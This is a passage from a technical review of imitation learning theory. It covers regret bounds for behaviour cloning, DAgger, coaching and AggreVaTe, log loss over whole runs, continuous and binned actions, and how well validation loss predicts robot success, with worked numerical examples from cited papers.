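If the teacher is deterministic and its policy is in the learner's class, the class error is zero on any set of states. Behaviour cloning can then do well too, and with a suitable loss it can match interactive methods. The class error matters when no policy in the class matches the teacher. It depends on which states the learner visits during training, so nobody knows it in advance, but engineers can estimate it afterwards from the error of the best-fitting policy on all the collected data.

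Spencer and colleagues sort problems into three regimes, according to whether the class contains the teacher and whether the teacher visits the states the learner will reach. They measure this overlap with a density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner visits a state than the teacher. C is an upper limit on this ratio over all states.

| Regime | Does the class contain the teacher? | Density ratio | Regret bound for cloning | Remedy |
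|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Falls to zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | The smaller of uCTε and T²ε | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Unlimited | T²ε | Queries to the teacher |

In the Goldilocks regime, the demonstrations show recovery, but less often than the learner will need it. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE, one of which runs the learner in a simulator, estimates the density ratio for each demonstrated state, and weights the demonstrations by these estimates. The regret is then at most uT times the sum of the weighted training error and the error in the estimated ratios. With T = 100, u = 1, C = 10 and a training error of 0.01, the bound for cloning is 10. If the weighted error is also 0.01 and the ratio error is 0.005, the bound for ALICE is 1.5. The method needs no further answers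 from the teacher, but it cannot make up for recoveries that are missing from the demonstrations.

The ledge without a rope belongs to the hard regime if the learner cannot match the teacher exactly. Even querying the teacher doesn't help, because u is as large as the horizon.

Many standard tests are easy for cloning. Spencer and colleagues cloned teachers on seven common control tasks from 25 demonstrations each. On CartPole, where the goal is to balance a pole, both teacher and learner scored the maximum of 500. On a simulated two-legged walker, the learner scored 5,349 and the teacher 5,496. The largest relative gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the learner scored 3,353 and the teacher 4,186, but scores on that task varied widely. Good cloning results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks where the learner cannot match its teacher. Spencer and colleagues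 call for benchmarks in which the learner and teacher have different policy classes.

### Coaching: an easier target

When the teacher is too hard to imitate, the learner can start with easier actions. He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (2012), describe two causes of difficulty: the policy class may be too limited, or the teacher may know things that the learner cannot infer from the state. They replace the teacher with a coach, who recommends the action with the highest value of

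λ × (the learner's current score for the action) − (the task loss of the action).

He et al. call this the hope action. Suppose the teacher's action has a loss of 0.10 and a score of 0.2, while another action has a loss of 0.15 and a score of 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the coach recommends the second action, which is slightly worse but much closer to what the learner already does. With λ = 0.05, it recommends the teacher's. The coach lowers λ from round to round, so its recommendations shift towards actions with lower loss. The coach needs access to the task loss to choose these actions, but the learner does not.

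The coaching theorem has the same form as DAgger's, but its class error measures how well the best policy matches the coach rather than the teacher. The proof relies on the hope action being the same as the teacher's once λ is small enough. In any given run, the two class errors can therefore differ only because of the early rounds, and the difference shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The theorem does not show that coaching overcomes a permanent limit of the policy class.

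The experiments are consistent with this. The learner chose which features of an example to acquire before classifying it, aiming for high accuracy at low feature cost. The teacher knew the correct class and could pick features that pointed to it, which made its choices very hard to imitate. On a digit recognition dataset, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while coaching improved in smaller steps and ended with a higher reward. Coaching outperformed DAgger in almost all settings across three datasets but still fell far short of the teacher. He et al. attribute the remaining gap to the limited policy class.

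### What low online regret does not guarantee

DAgger's theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, but a plain count of disagreements is not convex. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that with this count, no method that always picks a policy from the class can guarantee average online regret that tends to zero.

This can happen at a fork in a road where the teacher goes left. Policy A also goes left but then makes a mistake at every step, although it would make none on the right. Policy B goes right and makes a mistake at every step there, although it would make none on the left. Over 100 steps, each policy has a loss of at least 0.99 on its own states. But whatever mix of A and B the learner uses over the rounds, one of them has an average loss of at most 0.5 on the collected states. The average online regret is therefore at least 0.49.

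Li and Zhang solve this by choosing a policy from the class at random at every step, instead of once per episode. This makes the loss linear in the mixing weights, so no-regret methods for linear losses can be used. At the fork, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.5 on its own states, so its online regret is zero. But the class error is still 0.5, and with T = 100 and u = 1 the bound allows a regret of 50 on the true objective.

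Low online regret can also favour the wrong policy. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a skier who learns from a demonstrator. The demonstrator takes a fast route at no cost. One of the learner's two policies turns onto an easy route at the start and has a total cost of 1. The other follows the demonstrator, fails at the next step, and has a total cost of 99 over 100 steps. The two policies differ only at the start, where the second agrees with the demonstrator, so it has the lower loss in every round and every no-regret method settles on it.

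This does not contradict DAgger's theorem. If the second policy disagrees with the teacher only once in 100 steps, ε is 0.01 and u is 99, so the bound is 99 × 100 × 0.01 = 99, which equals the policy's cost. The regret against the teacher is within the bound, but the regret against the best policy in the class is 98.

Finding that better policy can take a very large number of queries. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the teacher is outside the class, a learner may need a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class to come within 1/4 of the best one, whether it queries the teacher or a simulator. For a task of 20 steps, the class in this worst case can contain about a million policies.

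### Learning with a policy class that is too small

A large class error also slows learning. In *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning*, Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020) mention a car that learned off-road driving with DAgger in three rounds, much faster than the usual theory predicts. They show that for smooth convex losses, the average loss approaches the class error ξ at a rate of about 1/N + √(ξ/N) after N rounds. Ignoring constants, the excess after 100 rounds is 0.01 if ξ is zero and 0.03 if ξ is 0.04. A richer policy class can therefore reduce both the final error and the number of rounds needed, if it is not too rich.

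If the policy class has to stay small, better data can still help. Li and Zhang (2024) trained several policies in each round on different random resamples of the data, then used their combined policy to collect new states. They tested this on four simulated robots, with 50 newly labelled states per round. The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers. When the learners had a single, smaller hidden layer, groups of five policies did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning on all four robots.

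Li and Zhang then checked on two of the robots whether the gain came from the data or from averaging several policies. A single policy trained on the group's data did about as well as the group, and a group trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. The gain therefore came from the states the group visited and the teacher labelled.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, instead needs a model that can represent the teacher's value function, which is the teacher's cost-to-go expressed in rewards. The values of actions can be simple even when the teacher chooses between two equally good actions by a complicated rule that a small network cannot reproduce. Because the learner never observes the value function, OVI considers a set of candidates and trains the policy against the one under which the policy scores worst compared with the teacher's actions. It trains one step of the task at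 a time, as in forward training, so that the states for each step are fixed before the policy for that step changes.

In Viano and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's network was 64 units wide, and OVI's advantage over DAgger and behaviour cloning was largest when the learner's network was much narrower. They also prove that interaction is essential to this result. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations and can represent only the teacher's value function, the amount of data it needs must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the teacher's policy class.

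## Which per-step losses come with a guarantee?

The bounds so far depend on ε, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the teacher. Training seldom minimises that rate directly, because it makes a poor training objective. Suppose a policy computes a score f in each state and steers right if f is positive and left if it is negative. A slight change to the policy's parameters usually changes none of its choices, so the rate stays the same and the training algorithm has no direction in which to improve.

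Engineers therefore minimise a loss that changes gradually with the score f. The margin m is f if the teacher went right and −f if the teacher went left, so a positive margin means the policy agrees with the teacher. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), the squared loss is (1 − m)² and the log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). If the policy steers right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the log loss is the negative log-probability of the teacher's action.

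### Calibration for a single decision

A loss is classification-calibrated if scores that favour the less likely action always have a higher expected loss than the best score. Suppose the teacher goes right 70% of the time in some state and left otherwise. The lowest expected log loss is 0.611, at a score of 0.85, while any score that favours left has an expected loss of at least 0.693. A learner within 0.08 of the minimum must therefore favour right. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) explains that the log loss is calibrated because it is convex and slopes downwards at a margin of zero. The hinge and squared losses meet the same condition.

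Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a learner's surrogate loss bounds its error rate if the loss is calibrated. Let z be the gap between the learner's error rate and the lowest possible one, and let r be the corresponding gap in surrogate loss. Then ψ(z) ≤ r, where ψ depends on the loss. According to *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014), ψ(z) is z for the hinge loss and z² for a squared loss that is zero at margins above 1. For the log loss, ψ(z) is at least z²/2. If r is 0.01, z is therefore at most 0.01 with the hinge loss, 0.1 with the squared loss and about 0.14 with the log loss.

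The theorem compares the learner with the best of all possible rules, which may lie outside the learner's policy class. In a restricted class, the policy with the lowest surrogate loss can have a very high error rate. Suppose the state is a single number x and the score is f = wx, where w is the only trainable parameter. In 90% of cases x is 1 and the teacher goes right, and in the other 10% x is 10 and the teacher goes left. Any positive w is wrong in 10% of cases, and any negative w in 90%. All three losses are still lowest at a negative w, because changing w moves the score ten times as far in the rare states.

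A guarantee can also fail when there are more than two actions. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) discusses a hinge loss by Crammer and Singer that penalises the learner unless the teacher's action outscores every other by at least 1. If the teacher chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, equal scores give an average loss of 1. Raising the score of the most likely action by a small amount d increases the loss to 1 + 0.2d, so the loss is lowest when all three scores tie, even though one action is more likely than the others. The log loss avoids this problem because its minimum is at the teacher's own probabilities, however many actions there are.

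### Log loss over whole runs

Calibration covers one decision at a time. Using it step by step to bound total cost gives the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid this by analysing the log loss over whole runs.

The class Π contains |Π| policies, including the teacher's, and the learner has n demonstrations. The total cost of a run lies between 0 and R. For a deterministic teacher, the argument has four steps.

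1. The log loss of a run is the sum of −log π(a|s) over its steps, which is the negative log of the product of the action probabilities. Multiplying that product by the probabilities of the state changes gives the probability of the whole run. The state changes follow the same rule under every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the demonstrated runs most probable.
2. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the squared Hellinger distance D² between the learner's runs and the teacher's. If a run has probability p under one policy and q under the other, D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible runs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.
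3. Let ρ be the probability that the two policies choose different actions at least once in a run. A deterministic teacher never produces a run that contains another action, so each such run by the learner adds its full probability to D². A small D² therefore means a small ρ, and Foster and colleagues use the bound ρ ≤ 4D².
4. As in Rajaraman and colleagues' argument for a linear rule, only runs with a mismatch can add regret, at most R each, so the regret is at most Rρ.

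Together these steps give

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The number of steps does not appear in this bound. With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,400 demonstrations, the regret is at most about 0.1R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

In the earlier proof for behaviour cloning, moving from the teacher's states to the learner's introduced a factor of T. Here the move introduces no such factor, because ρ is the same whichever policy is acting. The two policies visit the same states until they first disagree.

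The horizon can still enter through R or |Π|. If each step can contribute up to 1 to R, then R is T and the regret grows linearly with the horizon. If the learner also uses a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the regret becomes quadratic again, which agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound. Most current policies instead use the same network at every step.

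The theorem shows how quickly the chance of a mismatch during a run falls as demonstrations accumulate. It does not reduce the harm each mistake does. On the ledge without a rope, a slip rate of 0.01 per step still gives a 63% chance of at least one mismatch over 100 steps. Training with a count of disagreements, the hinge loss or the squared loss lacks the theorem's guarantee. Foster and colleagues note that with these losses, the error rate per step may fall no faster than log|Π|/n however many steps each run contains, even if the class has only two policies.

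Engineers can also use the regret bound Rρ to check a trained policy. On a run by the teacher, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the learner would have chosen all the teacher's actions. Since 1 − p is never more than log(1/p), which is the total log loss of that run, the regret is at most R times the average log loss per run, which engineers can estimate from held-out runs. A loss of 0.001 per step over 100 steps therefore limits the regret to 0.1R, even if the teacher is outside the learner's policy class. The estimate needs enough held-out runs to include rare states. The check is useless for a very random teacher, because even a perfect copy of a teacher that tosses a coin at every step has a log loss of 0.69 per step.

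### Random teachers and the value of interaction

When the teacher is stochastic, the regret generally falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(n) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here σ² measures how much the teacher's own random choices affect its cost. It is the sum, over the steps of a run, of the average squared difference between the cost-to-go of the action the teacher chose and the teacher's average cost-to-go in that state. If the teacher randomises only between equally good actions, σ² is zero and the faster rate returns, apart from a factor of log n.

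σ² never exceeds R², but it can be much smaller. If each step costs at most 1 and T is 100, then R² is 10,000. If no single action changes the teacher's cost-to-go by more than 1 in either direction, σ² is at most 100.

These bounds cast doubt on the usual argument for querying the teacher. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of T/n for every policy class, even if the teacher is deterministic, u is 1 and the learner can query the teacher during its own runs. For example, suppose one run in n, on average, starts in a particular state and stays there for all T steps. The teacher's action carries no penalty there, and the only other action carries a penalty of 1 per step. With probability about 37%, n runs all miss this state, and the learner has to guess. Querying during its own runs doesn't solve this, because the learner cannot make the state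 occur.

This result covers the worst case, and interaction still helps in particular problems. If each step has its own rule, queries can replace R in the bound with u. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the teacher chooses its first action by a very complicated random rule, and the second action can correct any first one. DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction, but a learner that has only demonstrations must learn the complicated rule. In another of their examples, one state reveals which policy the teacher is using. The teacher never visits that state, so neither demonstrations nor DAgger will show it, but a learner that seeks it out can identify the teacher's policy almost at once.

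Their experiments varied the horizon while keeping the total reward on the same scale. Regret did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did when a language model had to close open brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, which the theory represents by a larger Π, and a measure of the size of the teacher network's weights also rose with the length. This result fits the theory, but also shows that longer tasks can be harder to imitate for reasons other than compounding errors.

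### When the class does not contain the teacher

Training a language model to predict the next token is behaviour cloning with log loss, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A small student model usually cannot match a large teacher exactly, so the theorem's realizability assumption fails.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error can then grow with the horizon T again. Let D_min² be the smallest squared Hellinger distance that any policy in the class achieves. Even with unlimited data, minimising the log loss can select a policy whose D² is of order T × D_min². In general the regret is bounded by R times D, without the square. If D_min² is 0.0001 and T is 100, the bound is about 0.01R for the best policy in the class and 0.1R for the one that training can select, ignoring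 constants.

Log loss can also rank a good policy below a bad one because of a single rare action. Suppose policy A matches the teacher except that it gives zero probability to a token the teacher uses in one run out of a thousand. Policy B chooses tokens at random. Once the rare token appears in the training data, A's log loss is infinite, so minimising the loss selects B over A.

Rohatgi and colleagues limit this damage in two ways. If the teacher's probabilities are available, as they often are in distillation, engineers can replace the learner's probability inside the logarithm with

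(1 − λ) × learner's probability + λ × teacher's probability,

where λ is 1/(T²n). Policy A's loss on the rare token is then large but finite. The other method reduces the risk of an unlucky sample. It splits the data into several parts, trains a policy on each, and compares the resulting policies on data held back for the purpose. With both changes, D² should be at most about T log(Tn) times D_min², plus an error that shrinks with more data.

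No method that trains each step with its own loss can remove the factor of T in every task. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this even for a learner that knows the teacher's policy exactly but must choose its rule for each step without looking ahead. However, D_min² in their construction is 2^(−T), or about 10^(−30) for T = 100, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. They acknowledge that a stronger example has yet to be found.

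A method that compares whole runs can reduce the factor to a constant. It compares each policy with every other by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each run, and it limits the influence of any one run so that a single rare token cannot decide the outcome. The optimisation this requires is impractical for large policy classes. For a simple family of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can reach a constant factor. With only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can achieve a factor of T/K for any fixed K, though its running time grows quickly with K.

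### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements is not a useful measure of error for continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth rule from n samples to within about 1/n and still have an expected 0-1 error of 1. The Hellinger distance has the same problem. If two deterministic policies always differ by a tiny amount, their runs never coincide and D² is 2. Foster and colleagues' bound on regret is then 8R, which is more than any policy can incur.

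Engineers therefore measure how far the learner's action is from the teacher's, usually with squared error. Small distances might seem harmless in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is stable both on its own and under the teacher's control, that the teacher's policy is smooth, and that costs change gradually with states and actions.

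Even so, they construct a family of tasks in which errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. A learner can reach an average error of order e on the teacher's states, but in at least one of the tasks its regret is at least of order 1.05^T × e, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The instability comes from the learner's own reactions. Simchowitz and colleagues consider two possible systems, each with a teacher whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the teacher poorly. A learner that imitates the teacher closely will destabilise one of the systems, and its small errors will then grow at every step.

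This lower bound applies to any smooth policy that uses only the current state and whose noise, if any, does not depend on the state. An ordinary neural network trained with squared error fits this description. The bound holds for any training method, even if the learner is told the true cost.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Behaviour cloning with squared error drifted further and further from the teacher. A diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and removes the noise in stages, did better. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, as these errors did not accumulate.

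The result depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds. If the learner's policy also keeps the system stable, the regret is at most a constant times the training error. For example, if disturbances shrink by 10% per step and the learner's action never changes by more than the state does, that constant can be 30 whatever the horizon. Behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

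### Chunks, noise and bins

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies that robotics engineers already use. With action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before it looks at the state again. In a stable system, earlier errors fade during a long enough chunk, and the learner can't amplify them by reacting at every step.

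Chunking suits robots whose policy sets a target position for the hand while a fast low-level controller moves the joints. Zhang and colleagues point out that this controller stabilises the system the policy acts on. In an unstable system, executing several actions without new observations gives errors more time to grow.

For those systems they recommend adding random noise to some of the teacher's actions while collecting demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data show how the teacher corrects it. The theory still requires the system to be stable under the teacher's control. If it is, noise of a fixed size is enough, and the teacher does not have to label states from the learner's own runs, which DAgger requires.

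In a simulated running task, demonstrations with enough noise worked about as well as interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, interactive methods sometimes did worse than simple noise, partly because early learners reached poor states. The teachers in these tests were programs. Adding noise safely may be harder when a person operates a heavy robot.

Another option is to divide each continuous action into bins, so that the learner can use log loss again. Many robot models based on language models already do this. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove a regret bound of order

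T√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + T²ε_q

for stochastic teachers, where ε_q is the average distance between an action and the value that represents its bin. The system must be stable, and the policies must be smooth in the sense that nearby states lead to nearly the same action probabilities. More data reduces only the first term. If actions range from 0 to 1 and there are 500 equal bins, ε_q is at most 0.001, and with T = 100 the second term can be as large as 10.

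Cao and Xie also prove that no method can reduce the error from binning below the order of Tε_q (0.1 in this example) in every task. They reach that rate by training a second model to predict the next state. The policy then acts inside this model, and the robot carries out the resulting actions without checking its real state. This works in theory because the system is stable, but accurate prediction over a long run may be difficult. They suggest using the model over shorter stretches, much like action chunks.

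Evenly spaced bins are also safer than codes that another network has learned from the teacher's actions. A learned code can represent those actions accurately but others very badly. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which a learned code has a small average error on the demonstrations, but a policy using it has regret proportional to T even with unlimited data.

### Does a lower held-out loss mean a better robot?

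Many robot policies produce continuous actions, so a low validation loss does not come with the guarantee that log loss gives for discrete actions. Because testing a robot is slow, many engineers still use validation loss to choose which saved version of a policy to keep. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best version succeeded in 80.7% of runs on one simulated task, while the version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On another task the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Using more validation data did not improve the choice.

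Newer models have the same problem. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a chess-playing robot that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations. Its validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when its success rate was 0%. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

This is partly because some losses do not measure the error of the final action. In Cowling's experiments, described earlier, the held-out loss of diffusion policies and similar models was lowest at the first saved version and then rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes noise at every stage. As the network memorises its training actions, it pulls unfamiliar actions towards them at many of those stages, even while the final action gets closer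 to the demonstrator's. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through.

Measuring the final action directly avoids that problem but still does not rank policies reliably. At one point in training, the chess models' average error was between 22 and 24 mm for all five sizes of training set, but their eventual success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. Cowling trained one type of model four times on the same 200 demonstrations. The four models' action errors differed by about 1%, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten runs each.

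Other studies report a closer link between loss and success. In *UniWAM* (2026), validation loss fell steadily and success on real robots rose as the training data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings. *The Great March 100* (2026) compared three models on a range of physical tasks and found that lower action error went with higher success.

Cowling's results suggest how the UniWAM finding can be consistent with the failures. For each type of policy, lower action error was associated with higher success (rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88). But more demonstrations improve both measures, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced correlations about as strong. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. A falling loss can therefore confirm that more data is helping without showing which of two similar policies is better. *From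 Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) likewise found almost no correlation (+0.08) between validation loss and success at inserting an object across 21 saved policies.

Restricting the comparison can make held-out error more useful. For one of Cowling's models, the correlation between held-out error and success strengthened to −0.81 among runs in which the arm moved. Counting errors only at critical moments also helps. However, Huang and colleagues warn that this measure can be misleading for a policy that solves the task in a way the demonstrations don't show, and that it suits short tasks better than those that need planning or memory.

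Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to detect faulty runs, but using robot tests to choose between policies. The first recommendation is only partly tested, because the robot trials covered only the final version from each training run. Cowling also proposes a simple check for policies that never start moving the arm. Engineers would give the policy the opening frames of a held-out demonstration, when the arm is still at rest, and see whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

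## Should the learner count the later consequences of an action?

DAgger scores an action by how well it matches the teacher's in the same state. But an action also affects which states the learner faces next, and the teacher may be much harder to match in some than in others. A training objective can ignore this effect, add up the later mismatches, or add up the later costs.

### Three objectives

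Let π_n be the learner's current policy and π the policy that training will choose next. The immediate mismatch, F(π_n, π), is DAgger's loss in each round, and it treats the states that π_n visited as fixed.

The accumulated mismatch is T × F(π, π), the accumulated surrogate loss defined at the start, where the states change with π.

The third objective replaces mismatch with true cost. It averages Q_t(s,π), the teacher's cost-to-go after one action by π, over the states that π_n visited. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe, a method that minimises this cost-to-go.

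### A fork where the objectives disagree

Suppose the learner comes to a fork where the teacher takes path A. Path A leads to ten further steps, on which the learner, limited by its policy class, disagrees with the teacher 20% of the time. Path B has a true cost of 0.5, but the learner agrees with the teacher at every step after it.

| Objective | Path A | Path B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate mismatch at the fork | 0 | 1 | A |
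| Accumulated mismatch | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 | B |
| Cost-to-go if the teacher takes over | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| True cost if a mismatch on A costs 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A |
| True cost if a mismatch on A costs 1 | 2 | 0.5 | B |

Whether it helps to count later mismatches depends on their true cost, which is hidden from the learner. Minimising the accumulated mismatch leads the learner to the wrong path if each later mismatch costs 0.1, and minimising only the immediate mismatch does so if each costs 1. The cost-to-go uses the true cost but is still lower for A in both cases, because it is calculated as if the teacher acts after the fork, and the teacher would make no mistakes on A.

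Ross and Bagnell illustrate the same weakness with an example of two roads. The teacher drives quickly along a narrow road with cliffs on either side. No policy in the learner's class can do this. The learner could manage a longer, safer road, but minimising the teacher's cost-to-go leads it to take the narrow one, where it eventually falls off a cliff.

They use another cliff example to show the problem with counting mismatches. Once a car has driven off the edge, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a method that only measures agreement may learn to drive off. Adding up the mismatches over time does not fix this, because one disagreement at the edge followed by perfect agreement gives a low total. Using the cost-to-go fixes it, because driving off has a high cost-to-go when even the teacher could not recover from the fall.

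### The local term and the future term

Engineers usually train a policy by gradient descent, which changes its parameters θ in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. Let ℓ_t be the mismatch in the state at step t, averaged over the actions the learner might take there. The accumulated mismatch is the sum, over all possible runs, of a run's probability times its total mismatch. Both factors depend on θ, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms.

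1. Holding the probabilities of the runs fixed leaves the average over runs of the sum of ∇ℓ_t, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ.
2. Holding the mismatches fixed leaves the gradient of each run's probability times its total mismatch. The gradient of a probability p is p × ∇log p. The log-probability of a run is the sum of log π(a_t|s_t) over its steps, plus terms for the environment that do not depend on θ. This part is therefore the average over runs of the sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t), multiplied by the run's total mismatch.
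3. The mismatches up to and including step t cancel out of the factor for action a_t. They are already settled when the learner chooses a_t, and ∇log π(a|s) averages to zero over the learner's actions because the probabilities always sum to 1.

The gradient of the accumulated mismatch is then the average over runs of

Σ_t ∇ℓ_t + Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) × (ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T).

The first sum, the local term, reduces mismatch in the states the learner already visits. The second, the future term, makes an action less likely if large mismatches tend to follow it. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu et al., 2019) derives this split for policies in general, and *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) derives it for language models.

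Let p be the probability that the learner takes path A at the fork. The accumulated mismatch is the sum of a local part, 1 − p, and a future part, 2p, which gives 1 + p. As p rises, the future part grows twice as fast as the local part shrinks, so minimising the sum moves the learner towards B, whereas minimising the local part alone moves it towards A.

DAgger keeps only the local term. It collects new states in every round, but it never makes an early action less likely because of the mismatches that followed. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the local term on its own is generally not the gradient of any function, so training may not be minimising anything. In one of their examples, the learner also optimises a reward and cannot distinguish two states that the teacher can, and its policy oscillates forever. Training converges if the learner also receives the next step's mismatch as a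 negative reward, which restores the future term.

AggreVaTe also drops a future term. By the performance difference lemma, the learner's regret against the teacher is the sum, over the learner's steps, of the rise in the teacher's cost-to-go. AggreVaTe minimises this sum with the states held fixed, so it counts the later costs that the teacher would incur but not those that come from the learner's own later mistakes. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, point out that such an update can raise the learner's true cost even when the cost-to-go is exact.

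Policy gradient methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, avoid this problem by using the cost-to-go of the learner's current policy. The term for changing states is then zero, so leaving it out causes no error. However, these methods require access to the true costs and a new estimate of the cost-to-go every time the policy changes.

### A proof that local updates can stop short

Agrawal and colleagues prove that training with only the local term can settle on a worse policy than training with both. In their example, the learner chooses action a, b or c at each of two steps and earns a reward of 1 if its first action is b. Training does not use this reward. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher, which is the average, over the learner's choices, of the log of the ratio of the learner's probability to the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two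 policies match.

The teacher picks a, b and c with equal probability, except at the second step when the first action was a, where the probabilities are 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02. The learner can adjust how often it takes a at the first step and how often it repeats a afterwards, but it must always split the remaining probability equally between b and c, so it cannot match the teacher after a. The smallest mismatch it can reach there is log 2, or about 0.69.

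Training starts with equal action probabilities everywhere, which already match the teacher's at the first step. The local term for that step is therefore zero, so local updates never change the first-step probabilities, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. With the future term, training minimises the first-step mismatch plus 0.69 times the probability of a. At the minimum, the probabilities are 1/5 for a and 2/5 each for b and c, which raises the expected reward to 2/5. The accumulated mismatch is 0.182, compared with 0.231 under local updates.

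This improvement depends on which action earns the reward. Full updates make action a rarer because the teacher is hard to match after it, and in this example that happens to leave more probability for b. The teacher earns only 1/3, so local updates do no worse than the teacher. If a earned the reward instead, local updates would still give 1/3 but full updates would give 1/5. The proposition shows that dropping the future term can be harmful, but this change of reward shows that keeping it can be too.

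### When the objectives agree

In a realizable problem, the policy that matches the teacher in every state minimises both the immediate and the accumulated mismatch, because it produces no mismatches now or later.

Local updates can also be enough to find this policy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the teacher's policy in every reachable state if there are finitely many states, the learner has separate action probabilities for each one, and it never gives any action zero probability. Because the probabilities are separate, improving the match in one state cannot worsen it in another. This does not hold for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for many states.

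Minimising the cost-to-go leads to the same policy as copying the teacher if the teacher's action always has the lowest cost-to-go. If another action has a lower cost-to-go, AggreVaTe departs from the teacher even where the learner could copy it exactly.

AggreVaTe and DAgger also minimise the same quantity when the true cost is the number of disagreements with the teacher, whether or not the learner can match the teacher. Each wrong action then adds exactly 1 to the teacher's cost-to-go, so minimising the cost-to-go means minimising disagreements on fixed states, even though the true objective is the accumulated mismatch.

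### What AggreVaTe guarantees

To collect data for AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell let the learner perform the task up to a randomly chosen step. The learner tries an action there, and the teacher then takes over and finishes the run. The total cost from that step onward estimates the teacher's cost-to-go for that state and action. As in DAgger, each new policy trains on the examples from all rounds, but it learns to choose actions with a low cost-to-go instead of copying the teacher's actions.

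With unlimited data in each round, and once the effect of any early rounds in which the teacher helped has faded, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T(e_N + γ_N).

Here γ_N is the average online regret, now measured in cost-to-go. Each policy in the class has an average gap, over all the collected states, between the cost-to-go of its action and that of the best action, and e_N is the smallest of these averages.

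The loss in this bound already includes how serious each mistake is, so recoverability, u, does not appear. Suppose the learner errs in 1% of states over 100 steps, and its errors add 0.2 to the total cost on average, though the worst possible error would add 50. Leaving out online regret, DAgger's bound is 50 × 100 × 0.01 = 50, while AggreVaTe's is 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2. When a limited policy class makes some errors unavoidable, AggreVaTe can also steer the learner towards less serious ones. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a rough estimate of these costs may help, such as knowing that driving off a cliff is very bad.

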